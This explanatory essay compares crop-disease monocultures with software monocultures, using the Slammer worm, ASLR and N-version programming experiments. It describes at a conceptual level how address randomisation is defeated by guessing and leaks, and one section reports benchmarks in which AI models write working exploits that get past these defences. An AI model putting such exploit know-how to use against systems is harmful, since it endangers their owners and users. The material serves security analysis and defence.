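The loss was much smaller than the share of plants at risk. In July the government forecast a yield of 83.1 bushels an acre, but in December it put the figure at 71.7, about 14% lower. Drought caused some of that loss, although it also held back the fungus in the western Corn Belt. A shared weakness sets an upper limit on the damage, but the actual loss depends on conditions such as weather.

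Seed companies had enough resistant or partly resistant seed for only about half the 1971 crop, and the fungus had survived the winter. By late August, about 55% of the Corn Belt's acreage had slight or mild infection. Yet yields were the highest on record, mainly because the weather from mid-July to mid-August was cool and dry, so the harvest was a poor measure of the danger.

The harm an epidemic does also depends on what people can use instead. Sidik writes in *next pandemic could strike crops not people* that the corn blight destroyed more calories than the Irish blight, but that nobody starved because Americans had plenty of other food.

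*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* disputes the textbook account, in which careless breeders ignored the dangers of uniformity. It describes the epidemic as an unlucky result of a useful invention and notes that it lasted a single season. This description is fair to the breeders, but uniformity is still a risk, because we should expect a monoculture to fail rarely but severely.

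### Why mixed fields suffer less disease

The best-known trial of crop diversity, published in *Nature* in 2000, took place in Yunnan, in southwestern China. Youyong Zhu and colleagues planted a valuable glutinous rice, which is susceptible to the fungal disease blast, in the same fields as a resistant hybrid and compared it with glutinous rice grown alone. In the mixed fields, blast on the glutinous rice was 94% less severe and the yield of that rice was 89% higher, according to *Rice Today*, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute. By the end of the two-year trial, farmers had stopped using fungicides.

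Some of the extra yield may not have come from reduced disease. The farming charity ECHO notes in its summary that the glutinous plants were taller than the hybrids and may have caught more light when grown among them. It adds that some of the combinations Zhu's team tried did not control the blast.

Later work suggests that the Yunnan result was near the top of the range. *The genetic identity of neighboring plants in intraspecific mixtures modulates disease susceptibility* cites reductions in rice blast of 20% to 94% in the field. In its own experiments, which excluded epidemics, a plant's susceptibility depended strongly on which variety grew beside it, and some neighbours made rice more susceptible. A review of wheat leaf blotch, *Biology, taxonomy, genetics, and management of Zymoseptoria tritici*, concludes that mixtures can improve both yields and resistance, especially where farmers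 use little pesticide. But another review, *Optimizing Clubroot Management and the Role of Canola Cultivar Mixtures*, notes that farmers have no standard criteria for choosing which varieties to mix.

*Understanding the effect of component proportions on disease control* describes three ways in which a mixture of resistant and susceptible plants slows an epidemic. Resistant plants act as a barrier between susceptible ones. Susceptible plants are also fewer and farther apart, so more spores land where they cannot grow. Finally, a fungus that fails to infect a plant can trigger the plant's defences, which then work against strains that would normally have succeeded.

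Of the ways that mixing crop varieties slows disease, only the thinning out of susceptible hosts carries over well to the internet. A spore usually lands close to where it started, but a worm can reach a computer on another continent as easily as one in the next room. A Linux machine does not shield one Windows machine from another. A firewall can, but it protects a network of identical machines just as well. A failed attack on a machine also does not make it more resistant to the next one, unless somebody has installed software that reacts to attacks.

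### The epidemic threshold

Reducing the number of susceptible hosts far enough can end an outbreak. Let R be the average number of others that each infected host infects. If R is 0.5, a hundred infected hosts infect fifty more, those infect twenty-five, and the outbreak ends after about two hundred cases. If R is 2, the hundred infect two hundred, those infect four hundred, and the outbreak grows until it begins to run out of hosts. The epidemic threshold is R = 1, the boundary between dying out and growing.

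Suppose that R would be 4 if every host were susceptible. If hosts meet at random and only a fraction f of them are susceptible, each infected host infects 4f others, so the outbreak dies out when f is below 1/4, or in general below 1/R. Vaccination works by lowering f, and diversity could do the same. If a population of computers were split equally among k platforms with no flaws in common, a worm for one platform could infect only 1/k of the machines, and it would die out if k were greater than R.

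Whether this is practical depends on how large R is. The Slammer worm allows an estimate.

### The arithmetic of Slammer

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Its traffic overloaded networks, caused flight cancellations and put cash machines out of order, although the worm had no instructions to destroy anything.

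An infected machine sent copies of the worm to internet addresses chosen at random. The worm fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, and the sender did not have to wait for a reply, so a machine could send packets as fast as its connection allowed. Early in the outbreak, each infected machine sent an average of about 4,000 packets a second. An earlier worm, Code Red, had to wait for replies, and the number of machines it infected took about 37 minutes to double.

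There are about 4.3 billion internet addresses of the kind Slammer used, so roughly one random packet in 57,000 reached a vulnerable machine. The number of new infections per infected machine was therefore

4,000 × 75,000 / 4.3 billion ≈ 0.07 a second,

or one every 14 seconds. At that rate the number of infected machines doubles every ln 2 / 0.07 seconds, which is about ten. The measured doubling time was 8.5 seconds, give or take one, according to the same team's *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). The estimate may be slightly slow because 75,000 is a minimum count.

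R is this rate multiplied by the length of time an infected machine kept infecting others. Many sites began to block the worm's packets within an hour. If each machine had a full hour, it would have infected about 0.07 × 3,600, or 250 others, while uninfected machines were still plentiful. For comparison, measles, one of the most contagious human diseases, has an R of very roughly 15.

The table shows what would have happened if the owners of these 75,000 machines had divided them equally among several database programs that shared no flaws.

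| Number of programs | Machines open to one worm | Doubling time | Infections per machine in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75,000 | 10 seconds | 250 |
| 2 | 37,500 | 20 seconds | 125 |
| 4 | 18,750 | 40 seconds | 63 |
| 100 | 750 | 17 minutes | 2.5 |
| 250 | 300 | no growth | 1 |

If half the vulnerable machines had run a different program, Slammer would have taken twice as long to double, but that would not have come close to stopping it. Starting from one machine, the worm needed about 16 doublings to infect 75,000, which takes under three minutes if growth does not slow down. With half as many vulnerable machines it would have needed about five minutes, which is still too short for anyone to organise a defence.

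Moore and colleagues concluded that using less common software no longer gave much protection against worms. Attackers had seen little point in writing worms for a program on 20,000 machines or fewer, because packets sent to random addresses would rarely reach one. But a worm as fast as Slammer could infect all 20,000 in under an hour.

### Two platforms or millions?

Geer and Charney met at the USENIX conference in Boston on 30 June 2004, nine months after the report on Microsoft. Charney's main evidence was Slammer, which had slowed the internet down although it infected only a tiny fraction of one percent of the machines on it. *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004) quotes him as arguing that if so few machines could have such a broad effect, operating systems would have to be diversified "not into two but into millions". He added that an attacker faced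 with two platforms could write an attack for both.

"Millions" is far too high for Slammer itself, since about 250 database programs would have brought R down to 1. But the number needed rises with the number of machines that share the flaw. Had Slammer exploited a flaw in 100 million reachable computers, each infected machine could in theory have infected over 300,000 others in an hour, and stopping the worm would have taken more than 300,000 platforms. (In practice, the network would have become saturated first.) So Charney was right that no realistic number of separately written operating systems could stop a worm of this kind.

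He was also largely right about congestion. Slammer's traffic peaked at about 55 million packets a second. At the early rate of 4,000 packets a second per machine, fewer than 14,000 machines could have produced that traffic, so even a worm confined to one of four equally common programs might have reached the same peak. During the debate, a Google engineer told Geer that Google already ran several platforms and that an attack on Windows could still swamp its Unix servers. Geer answered that limiting each machine's bandwidth would help, a sensible measure that does not involve diversity.

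Diversity may make flooding more likely. A reader of *Monoculture Debate*, an account from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, imagined a market split equally between Microsoft, Apple and Linux. In that market, a worm that captured any one of the three could paralyse the network, so attackers would have three chances to find a suitable flaw. As in the case described earlier, one failure out of three is enough to cause harm.

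But flooding is only one kind of failure. If Slammer had wiped the disks of the machines it infected, splitting those machines evenly among four programs would have limited the loss to 18,750 instead of 75,000, however fast the worm spread. Another reader objected to treating the two outcomes alike: "No way is DDOS equivalent to having my hard drive wiped!" (DDoS, or distributed denial of service, means flooding a target with traffic from many machines.) Charney does not consider this limit on the share of machines lost, which is the main benefit of having a few platforms. The limit does not reduce the average loss over many years, as the earlier example of a million machines showed, but it keeps most machines working during the worst attack.

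Geer overstated what a cap on market share could do. He put no number on the threshold in his speech, but according to notes published by a listener, he told the moderator afterwards that system-wide failures become much more likely once one system has more than 50%, or possibly 43%, of the ecosystem. In the simple model above, those shares are the thresholds for outbreaks with an R of 2 and about 2.3, respectively. The threshold for Slammer was 0.4%. No single share is safe against every worm, because R depends on how fast the worm searches and how long infected machines stay connected.

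The audience sided with Geer before and after the debate, though by a smaller majority afterwards. The Princeton account's author voted for both speakers each time, agreeing with Geer that monoculture is dangerous and with Charney that its critics had no compelling remedy.

### Opponents who plan

Geer's speech relied on biology more than on worms. He pointed out that perhaps 1% of the *E. coli* bacteria in a person's gut are mutants, so no single poison is likely to kill them all, and the survivors can repopulate. He assumed that the lessons of nature apply to computers, and said that anyone who disagreed had to prove otherwise. This puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. An analogy has to be checked step by step, and three of the steps in this one are doubtful.

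One difference is that a fungus infects whatever it lands on, while an attacker chooses targets. Charney had made this objection before the debate, and Geer replied that "selection based on intention is like any other selection". In his view, an intelligent opponent only speeds up evolution. He also said that biological mutation is not random, which contradicts the usual view that mutations arise whether or not they are useful. But his argument does not depend on that claim, since natural selection works on random mutations.

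Geer was right that malicious software improves by selection, because attackers copy and develop whatever works. But intention not only saves time, it also lets an attacker hold a successful technique in reserve for a better occasion, which natural selection cannot do with a mutation. Geer's own example was the Witty worm of 2004, which appeared less than 48 hours after the flaw it used was disclosed and started from over a hundred machines at once. He inferred that somebody had prepared it in advance.

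Diversity gives less protection against an attacker who can save flaws for later. Suppose there are two platforms, and each year an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding a fatal flaw in each. If the attacker must use a flaw in the year it is found, the chance of being able to strike both platforms together at some point in five years is about 5%. If the attacker can save flaws, and nobody else finds and fixes them, the chance rises to about 17%. The chance of finding a flaw in a single shared platform over the same period is 41%, so a second platform still helps, but less than it would if failures were independent accidents.

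In the rice terraces of Yuanyang, farmers have grown many traditional varieties for centuries without major outbreaks of blast. The blast fungus there is a generalist that can live on a range of these varieties, and *Coevolution with spatially structured rice landraces* suggests that encouraging generalist strains may help to control disease. An attacker can make a worm a generalist by giving it several exploits, but this doesn't help defenders in the same way, because adding an exploit for Linux does not weaken the one for Windows. It does make the worm larger, which can slow it down. Slammer was fast largely because it fit into one packet, whereas Nimda, which had several ways of spreading, was 60 kilobytes.

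A second difference is that people can repair software. Gunderloy wrote in ADTmag that potatoes struck by blight are lost, whereas the makers of a database program hit by a worm start work on a patch. Corn growers had to wait until 1972 for enough resistant seed, but a software company can send a patch to every customer within hours.

Slammer was a poor example, though. Microsoft had released the patch months earlier, and at least 75,000 machines still lacked it. Since R was about 250, owners would have had to patch all but one in 250 of those machines to stop the worm. The number of unpatched machines would have had to halve eight more times at the pace Geer cited. Patching works well for removing a flaw before an attack and for helping victims recover afterwards, but it is far too slow to stop a worm whose infections double every ten seconds.

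Geer asked whether internet providers should demand proof of "immunization" before letting a computer connect, as schools do with children. Attestation could supply such proof, but it would help only against flaws that already have a patch. Every provider would also depend on the hardware that signed the proof.

The third difference, which Geer's answer about selection does not cover, is that selection does not spread resistance among the defenders' computers. When a poison kills most of the bacteria in a gut, the survivors multiply and their descendants inherit the resistance. The owner of a wiped Windows computer restores the same system from a backup, often because lock-in makes switching expensive. Some users do move to less common software to avoid attacks, and the Princeton account's author expected a properly competitive market to produce enough diversity in this way. But somebody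 must first write and maintain the alternatives, and there are few of them because of the work this takes.

Copies of a program, unlike organisms, are identical unless somebody makes them differ. At the debate Geer suggested using some of computers' growing power to create differences, for instance by giving every machine a different instruction set (the basic commands that its processor executes). Researchers at the University of New Mexico were already experimenting with such randomisation. If a machine could generate the differences automatically, Charney's millions of variants would no longer require millions of teams of programmers.

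## The US Air Force standard desktop and randomised copies of one program

In 2007 the US Air Force required every new desktop computer to run almost exactly the same versions of one operating system and one set of applications, the opposite of what Geer and colleagues had urged on governments four years earlier. The office of the Air Force's chief information officer wanted advice on the risks, and on 30 October eighteen speakers from industry and universities discussed them at a workshop in Virginia. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, who wrote the workshop report, advised the Air Force to go ahead, but they also wanted it to make the copies of its software differ from one another in ways that users would not notice.

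### Configuration, technology and trust attacks

Birman and Schneider classify attacks by who introduced the weakness. Configuration attacks exploit the way an administrator or user has set up a machine. Technology attacks exploit mistakes by the people who designed or programmed the software. Trust attacks exploit a network designer's assumptions about which machines can rely on each other.

| Attack | Effect of making machines alike | Recommended defence |
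|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Fewer mistakes, because experts can prepare one setup | A single locked configuration |
| Technology | One flaw reaches every machine | Artificial diversity |
| Trust | Fewer ways into the network than with diverse machines | Less trust between machines |

The case for a standard desktop rests on configuration attacks. Suppose local staff set up a thousand machines separately, with a 1% chance of a serious mistake on each. The chance that at least one machine is open to attack is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. If they instead copy one standard setup to every machine, and that setup also has a 1% chance of a serious mistake, there is a 99% chance that no machine is open. The average number of open machines is ten in both cases, just as the average loss was the same with or without diversity in the earlier example of a million machines. But an attacker who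 needs only one way into the network will nearly always find it in the first case and hardly ever in the second. The standard setup should also contain fewer mistakes, because experts prepare it. Schneier later preferred one operating system locked down by experts for the same reason.

A standard desktop makes technology attacks worse because a flaw in Windows or the mail program is present on every computer. Birman and Schneider expected the Air Force's decision to make these attacks more common, since attackers who could no longer exploit careless setups would look for flaws in the software itself. The Air Force therefore needed a defence before attackers made that shift.

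In trust attacks, diversity helps the attacker. Birman and Schneider therefore advised the Air Force to redesign its networks so that breaking into one machine gave less access to the others, though they admitted that no product on the market did this. They were also wary of running many servers on one physical machine. The software that separates the servers is itself a monoculture, and an attacker who breaks into it controls them all.

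The weak point in the advice is its lack of data. Birman and Schneider believed that most attacks at the time were configuration attacks, which they called "low-hanging fruit", but the workshop's participants saw no figures. Birman and Schneider assumed that the National Security Agency had some. Even good figures might have misled the Air Force, because a hostile state has no reason to reveal its cleverest attacks while crude ones still work. If technology attacks were already the main danger, standardising the desktops first and adding diversity later would have been the wrong order.

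They nevertheless became more confident. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, wrote that the conventional fear of monocultures "oversimplifies and misleads", and called a monoculture with automated diversity "a very sensible defense".

### Where the idea came from

Artificial diversity predates the argument about Microsoft. In *Operating system protection through program evolution*, Cohen (1993) proposed that computers automatically generate many equivalent versions of a program. According to University of Auckland lecture slides of the same title on his article, he counted two programs as equivalent if identical inputs always produce identical outputs. A computer can reorder instructions that do not depend on each other, replace an instruction with another that has the same effect, or insert instructions that do nothing. Cohen thought attacks succeeded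 largely because defences stayed the same while attackers kept changing their methods.

In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) stated the idea as a general rule, "avoid unnecessary consistency". A programming language leaves many details open, such as exactly where in memory a program keeps a piece of data. Compilers, which translate programs into processor instructions, usually settle these details the same way every time. Exploits often depend on these details, even though correct programs do not.

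To test this, they altered a widely used compiler so that it added between 8 and 64 bytes of unused space to the larger blocks of a program's temporary memory. A published attack on a Linux printing program failed against the altered version. The change had almost no effect on speed in their tests, and they estimated that it needed 10 to 15% more temporary memory. The trial was very small, with one attack on one program, and the compiler could choose from only eight amounts of padding.

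Forrest and colleagues expected that changing a program as it loads would take less effort than changing it during compilation, and that either would take much less than asking developers to write several versions. They also saw that the random details work like secrets, because an exploit depends on them and a well-behaved program does not. As with a password, the protection depends on how hard the details are to guess and whether they leak.

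### Hiding a program in memory

Address-space layout randomisation (ASLR) is the kind of artificial diversity that came into general use. A program's code and data occupy numbered places in memory, called addresses. Many exploits use a flaw to overwrite part of this memory and divert the program to instructions that serve the attacker, who usually has to know the address of those instructions.

If all copies of a program have the same memory layout, an attacker can find the address an exploit needs on a private copy and use it against every other copy. With address space layout randomisation (ASLR), the operating system picks a random starting address for each large block of the program when it loads. An exploit that contains the address from another copy then sends the program to the wrong place, and the program usually crashes.

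Engineers measure the randomness in bits. Each bit doubles the number of possible positions, so 16 bits give 2¹⁶, or 65,536. The next table shows how many of a million machines an attacker could expect to capture with one guess at each. The figure for Windows Vista comes from University of Texas lecture slides, and those for current Linux systems come from *Oreo* (2024), a paper on protecting ASLR against attacks that exploit the processor.

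| What the system randomises | Bits | Positions | Expected captures per million machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs in Windows Vista | 8 | 256 | 3,906 |
| Linux kernel code, by default | 9 | 512 | 1,953 |
| Shared libraries on 32-bit Linux with PaX (2004) | 16 | 65,536 | 15 |
| Ordinary 64-bit Linux programs, at most | 28 | 268 million | 0.004 |

Birman and Schneider urged the Air Force to move quickly from Windows XP to Vista because Vista randomised the addresses of the operating system and XP did not. Vista chose among only 256 positions, but even that would have protected more than 99% of the machines from a worm that made one guess at each.

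But it would not have kept them working. The programs on the other 996,000 or so machines would probably have crashed, since every copy still contained the flaw. Artificial diversity is weaker here than the four separate platforms of the earlier example, which kept three-quarters of the machines running after a fatal flaw in one platform. Birman and Schneider acknowledged that randomisation turns break-ins into outages and noted that availability is crucial in combat. A crash is much better than a break-in if the machine holds secrets, but the difference may be small for a unit that needs its computers during an attack.

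### How long guessing takes

An attacker can guess more than once. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) attacked the Apache web server on 32-bit Linux with PaX. Their version of Apache had no suitable known flaw, so they added one similar to a real flaw in an Oracle component. Apache replaced each crashed process with a new one that had the same random layout, so they could keep guessing.

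If the layout stays the same, the attacker can rule out each wrong position and needs about half of the 65,536 guesses on average, or 32,768. In ten trials, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, with an average of 216.

Choosing a new layout after every wrong guess only doubles the average number of guesses an attacker needs, to 65,536. The attacker can no longer rule out layouts already tried, so each guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right. One extra bit of randomness would give the same gain.

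Shacham and colleagues concluded that on 32-bit systems this kind of randomisation would slow a worm slightly but not stop it. The arithmetic supports this conclusion if their attack speed is realistic. Suppose a worm has a list of vulnerable machines, and each infected machine takes 216 seconds to capture another. The number of infected machines would double every 3.6 minutes, and in about an hour the worm could infect as many machines as Slammer did.

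A contributor to the Dailydave mailing list objected that the researchers had chosen unusually favourable conditions. They had apparently attacked over a local network, where connections are about a hundred times faster than across the internet, and their server accepted 150 connections at once. If the attack took a hundred times as long, each capture would need six hours and the worm about four days. That delay matters for worms because it gives people time to respond, but a patient attacker could still capture a single valuable server in six hours.

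Shutting the server down automatically after repeated crashes would interrupt the guessing, but it would also let anyone who could crash the server take it offline. Shacham and colleagues preferred moving to 64-bit computers, which have far more addresses. They expected these computers to provide at least 40 bits of randomness, which would take about 115 years on average to guess at the pace of their experiment.

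Actual systems have less randomness than hoped, as the table shows. At the same pace, guessing 28 bits would take about ten days on average, although it would cause more than a hundred million crashes, which would be hard to overlook. The Linux kernel has only nine bits, but a wrong guess there can crash the whole computer, so an attacker may get only one try.

### Leaked addresses

Attackers can often avoid guessing addresses. ASLR usually moves each large block of a program as a unit, so the distances within the block stay the same, and anyone who learns one address can calculate the others. A second flaw that reveals a little of the program's memory may therefore undo the protection, however many bits of randomness ASLR uses.

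A leak can happen without a flaw in the program. Carefully timing a processor's operations can reveal where code is in memory, and *Oreo* found that such attacks reduced the remaining randomness to zero bits. Adding more bits of randomness made no difference. Birman and Schneider also warned that the record a program leaves when it crashes may contain the secret.

Finer randomisation can make one leaked address less useful. A compiler can shuffle the functions inside a library, which according to Shacham and colleagues adds 10 to 12 bits of randomness. But the layout then stays fixed until someone recompiles the library, and any user of the machine can read it. The files also differ between copies, which complicates security tools that compare a file with a known fingerprint. Attestation would have the same problem, because a verifier would need a different expected value for every copy.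 Randomising addresses when the program loads leaves the stored file unchanged, which is a good reason to prefer it on devices that must prove what they are running.

Barrantes, Ackley and colleagues (2003) used another form of artificial diversity in *Randomized instruction set emulation to disrupt binary code injection attacks*. They gave each program its own private set of processor instructions, so that injected code would be gibberish. Birman and Schneider reported that such code typically stops after two to four instructions. But Shacham and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can reuse instructions already in the program instead of injecting new ones.

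Diversity can also protect a program without relying on a secret. *N-Variant Systems*, by Cox, Evans and colleagues, describes running several variants of a program side by side on the same input and watching for differences in their behaviour. The variants are chosen so that an input that takes over one should fail on another. An attacker then has to compromise all of them at once with the same input, so a break-in becomes one of the cases where every system must fail before harm follows. The drawbacks are that the computer does the same work several times and that a disagreement between variants may stop the service.

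### AI-written exploits

Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) is now standard. *Cybersecurity through Entropy Injection*, a 2025 paper, lists it in Windows 10, Linux and macOS, with 13 to 28 bits of entropy depending on the system and the part of memory. Attackers can now also use AI models to write exploits.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave several models 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Each came with an input that triggered the flaw, and the model had two hours to turn it into a working exploit. The researchers first ran the tasks with the standard defences off, then repeated those that a model had solved with the defences on.

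| Model | Exploits without defences | Exploits that worked with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 54 | 3 |
| Four other models together | 38 | 0 |

The defences stopped about 71% of Mythos Preview's successes, 83% of GPT-5.5's and all of those of the four weakest models. Randomisation was not responsible for the whole reduction, because Wang and colleagues switched on other protections at the same time. The results probably understate what a determined attacker could do, because each model had only one attempt at each task.

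*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, another test, which is more directly relevant to the purpose of diversity. Its scoring program replays certain steps of an exploit on several randomised memory layouts, so an exploit that only contains the right address for one layout fails. Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 through 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

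Such an exploit adapts to the layout it encounters, so the attacker doesn't have to repeat the work for each copy. In *SoK*, a 2014 survey of automated diversity, Larsen, Homescu and colleagues had thought that this repeated work would usually make adjusting an attack to each copy impractical. Randomisation still makes the first successful exploit harder to write, but after that each further machine is no harder to attack than the last, so the fleet is again a monoculture for that attacker.

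Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, expect defences that only make an attack tedious to lose much of their value, since a model can work through dull steps quickly. They distinguish these from hard barriers, and they count kernel randomisation as one. In their tests, though, Mythos Preview produced nearly a dozen Linux exploits that combined two, three or four flaws, and some used one flaw just to find out where the kernel was. These exploits gave full control of the machine to someone who could already run programs on it. The model also found Linux flaws that an outsider could trigger over the network, but it could not exploit any of them.

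The model did better against FreeBSD, an operating system whose kernel is not loaded at a randomised address. It found a 17-year-old flaw and, without human help, wrote an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of a server. The comparison with Linux is imperfect, because the vulnerable FreeBSD code also lacked a common check for overwritten memory. But without randomisation, the attacker did not have to find a leak first. Kernel randomisation therefore seems well worth having, though it will be worth less as models get better at finding leaks.

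AI has also made slow patching more dangerous. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, studied flaws that vendors have patched but that remain on many machines, where attackers can learn from the patch what to look for. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Mythos produced its first demonstration exploit for a Windows kernel flaw within 31 minutes. This strengthens the case for a standard desktop, because an organisation that can test a patch on one configuration and send it everywhere the same day leaves attackers much less time than one that must test it on fifty. Birman and Schneider listed easier patching among the benefits of uniformity but left it out of their analysis.

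### Mistakes that every copy keeps

Randomisation protects against exploits that depend on details a programmer never specified, but not against mistakes in what the program is supposed to do. If a login page accepts an empty password, every equivalent copy accepts it too, since Cohen's definition requires the same output for the same input. Forrest and colleagues accepted this limit from the start. Birman and Schneider added that the methods they reviewed could not repair a badly designed standard and did not cover programs in interpreted languages, which another program reads and carries out.

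Flaws of this kind occur in software that other systems rely on for security. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a critical mistake in a cryptography library that let an attacker bypass checks on certificates, the signed documents that computers use to prove their identity. Loading the library at a random address would not have prevented the bypass.

Randomisation also doesn't help if a signing key is stolen. It changes where the checking program sits in memory but not which signatures the program accepts, so a million randomised devices that trust the same key will all accept a signature made with it. To guard against a stolen key, devices must trust different keys or require more than one signature. If the problem is a mistake in the program's logic, protection requires a program written by someone else, and even that fails if the second programmer makes the same mistake.

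## Whether separately written programs fail independently

The idea of having several teams write the same program separately is older than the idea of randomising copies of one program. In N-version programming, N teams work from one specification without consulting each other, a computer runs all N programs on the same input, and a voter accepts the majority answer. By the mid-1980s engineers were relying on two-version designs. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if they disagreed. A Swedish railway turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed.

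The case for the method depended on separately written programs failing independently. If they did, two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would fail together on one in a million. Some advocates argued that each version could therefore be less reliable than a single program would have to be. One suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

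Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes a large test of the rule. In it, 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote the same program in Pascal for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program took in radar points, checked fifteen conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius), and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other.

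Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The tests were different for each program because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a 28th program that had already come through several million tests. The inputs represented unusual radar events, and they estimated that a million of these would take about twenty years of real use to occur.

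The programs were reliable. In a million tests each, six of the 27 never failed, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and the worst failed 9,656 times. The average was about 700 failures.

But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 tests on which two or more versions failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* calculates from the individual failure rates that independent programs would have produced about 127.

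| Versions that failed on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The evidence against independence is strongest in the tests on which three or more versions failed. There were 704 of these among the million tests, and fewer than one would be expected if the versions had failed independently at the same rates.

A shared teacher cannot explain the joint failures, because programs from different universities failed on the same tests. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 tests, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3.

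### Why they erred on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more versions. Some of the faults that only one programmer made were simple slips, such as typing the wrong variable name. The shared ones were subtler. For example, one condition depends on whether three points lie on a straight line, which a programmer can check by measuring the angle at one of the points. The angle is 180 degrees if that point is between the other two and zero if it is at an end. More than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. The mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

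Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. In exact arithmetic the two comparisons are equivalent, but a computer rounds its numbers, and in borderline cases the rounding changed the answer.

Knight and Leveson suggested that different people make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. The students' questionnaires support this, as they gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts had troubled them most. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to improve. Testing may also play a role, since it easily catches careless slips and leaves a higher proportion of mistakes that come from a common misconception.

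Programs can even fail together without containing the same mistake. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson report that many of the faults behind joint failures looked unrelated and were sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs. The programs failed together because the same difficult inputs triggered these faults.

### The critics and the reply

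The reply was aimed mainly at Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), an early proponent of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They made two main objections. One was that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise, with too little testing, too small a problem and no rules for communication, instead of N-version programming as UCLA practised it. The other was that UCLA's own experiments had come out differently. In one, six teams wrote a flight-control program, and the 82 faults they removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

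Knight and Leveson answered that their programs, though described as casual, failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They had enforced isolation just as UCLA had, and some of their programmers lived 3,000 miles apart. The UCLA experiments had also used students, and experience did not clearly protect against shared failures, since an Irvine participant with over ten years of professional programming shared failures with a Virginia student who had none. Their specification was short because it covered only what the program had to do, while UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ.

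Their best answer addressed why their results differed from UCLA's. UCLA had counted identical faults but had not measured how often the programs failed on the same input, which matters because a voter compares only outputs. A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included Kelly, measured this on 20 programs written with a method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence.

Knight and Leveson were right to reject independence, but it is less certain how strong the dependence usually is, and their problem may be an extreme case. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, points out that their launch program combines many conditions with a logical "or". If one condition is true, the combined result is true whatever the others are, which hides any error in them. Errors in different programs therefore tend to become visible at the same moments, when nothing is hiding them.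 Bishop estimates that this effect alone could multiply joint failures by ten or even a hundred. The NASA programs left little room for this effect, yet a majority vote of three versions was still only about four times as reliable as a single version on average.

The critics also had a point about careful development. Bishop reports that in a later flight-control experiment with a stricter procedure, an average group of three versions was 13 times as reliable as a single version after the first round of acceptance tests. After the second round, 11 of the 12 programs had no known faults, which left few faults for the programs to share.

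Voting helped even in the 1986 experiment. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, reanalysed the data and found that an average single version failed about 698 times in a million and an average two-out-of-three vote about 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed about once in a million, so correlation removed most of the theoretical benefit but left a useful amount. Nobody can tell beforehand how much will be left. In the NASA data, the improvement ranged from 2-fold to 64-fold, depending on which sensor failures the researchers simulated.

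### The difficulty of inputs

Eckhardt and his colleague Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation in 1985. Suppose that each input x has a difficulty θ(x), defined as the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the failure rate of a typical version. Now pick two versions whose authors never met. On input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all inputs gives

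probability that both fail = p² + variance of θ.

The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. If every input is equally hard, the variance is zero and the rule for independent failures holds. Otherwise, two versions fail together more often than the rule predicts.

For example, if 1% of inputs each cause 10% of versions to fail and the rest cause no failures, the average version fails on 0.1% of inputs.

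| What fails | If failures were independent | With the difficult inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two versions together | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A majority of three | 3 in 1,000,000 | 280 in 1,000,000 |

Two versions fail together a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. If the first version fails, the input must be one of the difficult ones, on which the second version has a 10% chance of failing rather than its overall 0.1%.

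The programmers in this model do not copy from each other, attend the same lectures or misread the same sentence, yet their programs still fail together. Keeping teams apart is therefore not enough to make their programs' failures independent.

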